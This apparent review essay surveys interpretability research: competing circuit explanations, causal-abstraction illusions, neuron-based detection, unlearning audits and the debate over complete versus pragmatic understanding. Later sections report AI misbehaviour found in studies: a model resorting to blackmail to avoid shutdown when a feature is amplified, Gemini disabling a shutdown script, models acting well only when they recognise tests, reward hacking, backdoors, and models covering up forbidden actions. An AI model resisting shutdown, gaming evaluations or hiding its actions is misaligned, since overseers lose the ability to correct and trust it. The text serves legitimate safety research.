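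Suppose we hypothesize that A in the exclusive-or network stores "at least one". For the input 0, 1, scrubbing can then replace A's activation with its activation on 1, 1. This changes the output from 1 to 2, which refutes the hypothesis. If we instead hypothesize that A stores the count, the replacements can come only from 0, 1 and 1, 0, so the output stays the same. But scrubbing cannot detect when a hypothesis is too detailed. The hypothesis that A stores the exact pair of inputs would pass automatically, because the only allowed replacement would be A's own value.

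### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations can pass tests like these, using networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. The main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits by running each candidate subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

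They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for exclusive-or and trying to assign their gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. In one network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas could fit perfectly. Two of them, "at least one, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and fit the same neurons, with the meanings of high and low activation reversed. But under each formula, either of two neurons could represent "at least one" or its opposite, "neither", so the test did not show where the network computes it.

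When Méloux and colleagues went from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the numbers, so a large model that needs its capacity for many tasks might have fewer explanations. The researchers acknowledge that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

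### Alternative circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the Mary and John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each one ranks the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, even with all other connections set to zero. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, a new search still found a good circuit.

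Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task. Their results could also mean that the test is too easy. It only compares the scores of two names, and a search over 32,000 connections may find shortcuts that the model does not normally use. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. So a circuit that works alone may not work when the rest of the model is active.

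Some models seem to use several mechanisms at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama 2 in which parallel pathways produced the same answer during step-by-step reasoning. In such cases, more than one explanation is correct, and presenting one pathway as the whole mechanism is a mistake.

Neuron groups can have alternatives too. Cammarata's essay describes a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal made the model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used three smaller models to test how much of such a group is necessary. One question was who killed the father of the film's main character. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, which changed the answer to "Simba". He then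 tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that replacing the activations of four neurons was enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba".

Across the three models, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less sure of its original answer, but on only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

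### A mapping that can fit anything

Causal abstraction also depends on how researchers map variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that every layer can lead to every output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order.

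An unrestricted mapping between a layer's activations and an algorithm's variables can work like a lookup table. If every input puts the layer in a different state, the mapping can give each state a new code in which the algorithm's variable has its own slot. After the value in that slot is swapped, the mapping can translate the new code back into whatever activations make the network give the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

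Training can find such mappings in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible, reversible neural network as the mapping and tested Pythia language models on the Mary and John task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Even models with random weights, which cannot do the task, reached an IIA of 100%. With linear mappings, IIA rose over the course of the language model's training, roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

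### Patching through a dormant pathway

A linear mapping can also be misleading. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that can occur when researchers patch a direction in activation space. The direction may combine one neuron that carries the relevant information but doesn't affect the output and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

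A network with three neurons, much like their own toy example, shows how this works. It has to copy a number *x*, and it computes

*h*₁ = *x*,  *h*₂ = 0,  *h*₃ = *x*,  output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

The third neuron does all the work. Nothing reads the first, and the second is always zero. Now take *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source, and patch the direction that raises *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron:

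| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what it would be if this direction stored *x*, and the same holds for every pair of inputs. So the direction gets a perfect score, although the network never uses it to copy a number. The score is misleading because the patch activates a normally dormant pathway through the second neuron. Patching *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone reveals the problem, since neither changes the output. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task.

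Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that a direction is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the model normally gets its answer.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

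Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains, and they rarely know the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip of about 3,500 transistors that was used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games.

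Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, a similar number stopped all three games from running, and a few stopped only one game. Those few transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that only one game happened to depend on, so it would be misleading to call one of them the "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Jonas and Kording also checked which transistors' activity followed the brightness of the screen, and searched for patterns across the whole chip. With these methods they found plenty of structure, but not how the chip is organised.

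Engineers explain this chip in terms of parts such as its registers, arithmetic unit and clock, so the result shows that common methods can miss an organisation that exists. Neural network researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists, such as the ability to swap exact values between inputs, but they have no engineer's diagram to check their answers against.

### Ways to rule explanations out

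One response is to restrict the mapping, usually by requiring it to be linear. This prevents the lookup-table trick but not the dormant-pathway illusion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks have done so. A linear test could miss a variable stored this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be.

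Another test is whether the explanation predicts what happens on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mapping on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. This is a strong reason to keep the training and test examples clearly different.

Success on new inputs also doesn't prove that an explanation is true. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affect its answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also affected answers to new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly vary from question to question. The model relies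 on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In their zebra finch example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. The sudden change also disrupts other regions, so the loss of song does not show what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation a part performs, then predict what an intervention should change, when the change should occur, and what should stay the same.

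*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general standard for such tests. The title refers to a study in which a routine analysis of brain scans seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. The paper treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, and defines its error as

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

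where *D* measures how far apart the answers are. If the questions are interchange interventions and *D* is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then IIA equals 1 − *L*. Researchers would state in advance which questions count, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would also report their uncertainty and compare the result with that of a randomised network.

In this framework, when many explanations fit, the remedy depends on the cause. If the mapping is too flexible, researchers should restrict it. If the network has several sufficient pathways, they need more varied interventions. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer all of them correctly. Simplicity can't always decide between the remaining explanations, because mirror-image pathways are equally simple. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that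 fit equally well.

### When two explanations count as the same

Having several explanations is less of a problem if they are equivalent. In the exclusive-or network, "count" in A and "at least one" in A − B both have perfect scores, and anyone who knows one can work out the other by adding or subtracting B. Méloux and colleagues mention a parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe a system differently but predict the same motion.

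Conflicting explanations cannot always be treated as equivalent versions of one explanation. If two explanations predict different outputs after the same intervention, at most one is right about that intervention. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm alone. In each of *n* rounds, they check for both models whether two variants of one model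 have more similar activations than a variant of each. If *s* is the number of times this is so, out of 2*n* checks, then

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the models use the same algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar, *s* is 2*n* and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the Mary and John task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models but at least 0.73 within each family, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method could let researchers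 study a small model in place of a large one. But researchers still need to know each model's circuit well enough to change only what lies outside it, and the comparison of activations is again linear.

### Which problems come from grouping

A full list of weights avoids some of these problems. It predicts the result of every swap exactly, so researchers don't need to map variables to activations or choose between competing interpretations of a neuron. The lookup-table trick and the dormant-pathway illusion arise only when researchers translate activations into something else. In the three-neuron example, the formula immediately shows that *h*₁ doesn't affect the output and that *h*₂ is always zero.

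Other problems remain even when an explanation describes individual weights. If either of two pathways can produce an answer, removing one weight may change nothing, and the list alone does not show which pathway was responsible. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring and tested its smallest parts, so their misleading results did not come from grouping parts together.

Networks with different weights can also perform the same computation. In the exclusive-or network, doubling neuron B's incoming weights and bias and changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −1 leaves every output unchanged. Each list of weights correctly describes its own network, but comparing the lists would show differences that don't affect the output. To recognise that both networks subtract the same amount, we have to describe what neuron B contributes, and that description is already an explanation in terms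 of parts.

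## What the explanations have been used for and how complete they must be

An explanation can help someone find or fix a fault even if it leaves out most of the network or is one of several that fit. To judge its usefulness, we have to compare it with the simpler methods people would otherwise use, such as searching for keywords, reading what a model writes while it works, or changing the prompt.

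### Neurons as detectors and steering tools

Shone and Dunlap made such comparisons for single neurons in open models in November 2026. Most tools for detecting something inside a model need training. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations using labelled examples. Neurons need no further training, so the researchers only had to choose suitable ones. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected them using the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the words its output promotes according to the J-lens.

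The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when no labelled examples exist yet, such as when a new kind of misuse appears.

Learned features have also had to compete with simpler methods. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built classifiers for text about biological weapons. Classifiers that used features had advantages in a few situations, but those trained on the raw activations were a strong baseline and much simpler. Probes remain a standard choice. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score, which a probe can do without explaining how the model came to cheat.

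Researchers can also use neurons to steer a model. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, adding more of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Steering of any kind can fail, however. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the activations along a direction taken from a probe designed to detect such models worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

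### Auditing finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model, meaning one trained further, usually on a narrower set of examples, with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults. Some had backdoors, some misbehaved widely after training on one narrow kind of bad example, and some had picked up a trait from another model's outputs, even though the outputs seemed unrelated to the trait.

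Comparing the original and finetuned models identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and helped an auditor find those behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model may still apply after finetuning. The method requires the weights of both models, which an outside auditor of a commercial model may not have.

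They also examined "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The usual check is a multiple-choice exam. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. On 1,987 cybersecurity questions, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, the level of random guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

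Each model that they examined had about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. The researchers identified two main ways in which training had hidden the knowledge:

- Some methods created something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the exam were of this kind.
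- Others blocked the answer near the output. It seemed to form in the middle layers, but the last layers suppressed it. In these models, neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and with one method hundreds of times.

Two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations in one direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. Removing this shift raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

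Comparing the probabilities of four answers, which requires no access to neurons, was enough to discover that the knowledge remained. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had also shown something similar in 2024 without analyzing neurons. They retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The neuron analysis added an account of how the knowledge was hidden, which could help developers see why a low exam score is misleading.

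### Predicting which feature leads to blackmail

Two features can look alike but have different effects. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The results differed because the two features influence different later features. The second mostly influences features for colour codes used in programming, so the researchers predicted that it would matter for a question about the code for green. Suppressing it there changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

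The researchers ranked each feature's connections by their virtual weights, adjusted for how the connected features are active together on real text. This adjustment reduces the effect of interference weights between features that rarely occur together. They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given question, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which. In the table, a score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and random guessing would average 0.5.

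| What Opus saw about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, this improves the average rank from about 2.4 to about 2.1. The connections help, but usually not enough to identify the right feature.

The same method gave a clearer result in a safety test. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model generally recognises the set-up as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on it, and the rest connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening any of the others had no effect.

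For a handful of candidates, it would be simpler to strengthen each one and see what happens, which is how the researchers checked their prediction. Reading the connections would save more work with thousands of candidates. The experiment also shows only what the feature can cause when artificially strengthened, not that desperation would lead the model to blackmail anyone in normal use.

### The case for partial understanding

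In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why disappointing progress had led their team to give up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and ablation experiments were hard to interpret because backup parts take over when a part is removed. Models designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones. The behaviours that worried people also increasingly involved long chains of reasoning and tool use, which most existing methods handle badly.

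They also thought researchers in the field could easily fool themselves. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. But autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

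They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models whose solution would be real progress towards making future AI safe. A proxy task can still be about understanding. For example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. They also suggest starting with the simplest method and trying more complicated ones only if it fails.

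In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

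In the other example, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, without needing access to its activations, and saw that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

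### The case for complete circuits

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also worked on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Such circuits could help to distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, for instance that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

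The other reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see which changes will break it. Gao thinks many practical methods will certainly fail eventually, and that their users hope they last long enough.

The Sonnet 4.5 case gives this argument some support. According to Google DeepMind's account, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone. The researchers had to experiment further to work out what was happening. So the steering showed that 0% was too low, but we can't be sure that 8% is the rate at which the model would misbehave outside a test.

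Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give good feedback. Researchers can measure how much worse a model becomes when they replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description, or when they apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Tigges and colleagues later made such replacements for single neurons. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

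Gao cites as evidence of progress that each head in the Mary and John circuit has 64 channels, whereas in weight-sparse models about half a dozen channels and neurons in total can explain a behaviour of similar difficulty. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the weight-sparse models were built to be readable, and that neurons outside the chosen circuits are much harder to interpret. The next goal would be a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, from 2018, which might reveal recurring patterns that make larger models easier to understand.

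A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could ever fully understand a model, for much the same reason as Lillicrap and Kording. The commenter argued that answering even one question with certainty would be no easier, because we would have to rule out any hidden structure in the model that could change the answer. If Gao would accept strong but incomplete evidence, the commenter saw little reason to call the approach ambitious.

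Another commenter supported Gao's side, arguing that if developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and could help developers correct the cause.

The two sides disagree mainly about where the next researcher should work. Nanda and his colleagues call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't want it to stop, but they would judge it by its results on practical tasks. They also want work that produces useful results within about ten years, and preferably within two to five. Gao accepts that complete understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies the risk.

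### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed many of the methods for splitting models into features, has since moved closer to Nanda's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. Over the past year it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels.

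Methods that look inside a model are becoming more urgent, though they don't necessarily have to be complete, partly because people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The shutdown example, in which reading the model's reasoning was enough, is therefore a weaker guide to newer models.

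Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey adds that training meant to make models behave well often changes their behaviour only in narrow contexts, and the team wants to predict this.

Researchers elsewhere have become more hopeful about detailed explanations. Cammarata, whose work on neurons appeared two months earlier, thinks the outlook is far better than he had feared. He proposes studying the network's neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run many experiments.

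### A workspace above the circuits

The Anthropic team's main example of a higher-level explanation is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It begins with the observation that people can describe some of what happens in their brains, such as a plan for buying ingredients, but not the processes that maintain their posture. In the study of the mind, global workspace theory explains this difference by proposing that a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once.

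Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises evidence for a similar division in language models. Researchers used the J-lens to identify a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, which they called the J-space. When someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, its answer tends to match the J-space. Claude can also change what is there when asked to think about something. The researchers found that the model uses these patterns for flexible reasoning in several steps, while a much larger amount of processing runs automatically. This division developed during training without anyone designing it.

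This explanation leaves out particular neurons and heads but still makes testable predictions about which information a model can report or use in a new way. It covers only what the patterns do, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. However, Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, notes that many people read the study as a claim that Claude is conscious.

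A list of words leaves much of the computation unexplained. It can show that "Texas" is active between "Dallas" and "Austin", but a circuit is still needed to show how the model gets from one to the next. The list also mostly leaves out automatic processing. A missing word is weak evidence that the model isn't using a concept, because the original lens can miss intermediate steps that the improved J++ lens reveals more reliably, as Anthropic reported in October.

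The comparison with a workspace may also go too far. If the middle layers keep concepts active, a small change there should affect the output for longer than a change elsewhere. Elie tested this in *J-space, open models*, an informal project on open models that an AI agent carried out with little supervision. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a change in the middle layers of a Qwen model seemed to last well, as it was still 56% as strong at a distance of 96 tokens as at 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens, it was only 26% as strong, and it kept shrinking with distance. The effects of changes in the early layers lasted longer. However, these results are averages over many texts, which could hide a concept that a model keeps active for one task.

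Another Anthropic method describes activations in whole sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. AI agents that used the method also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.
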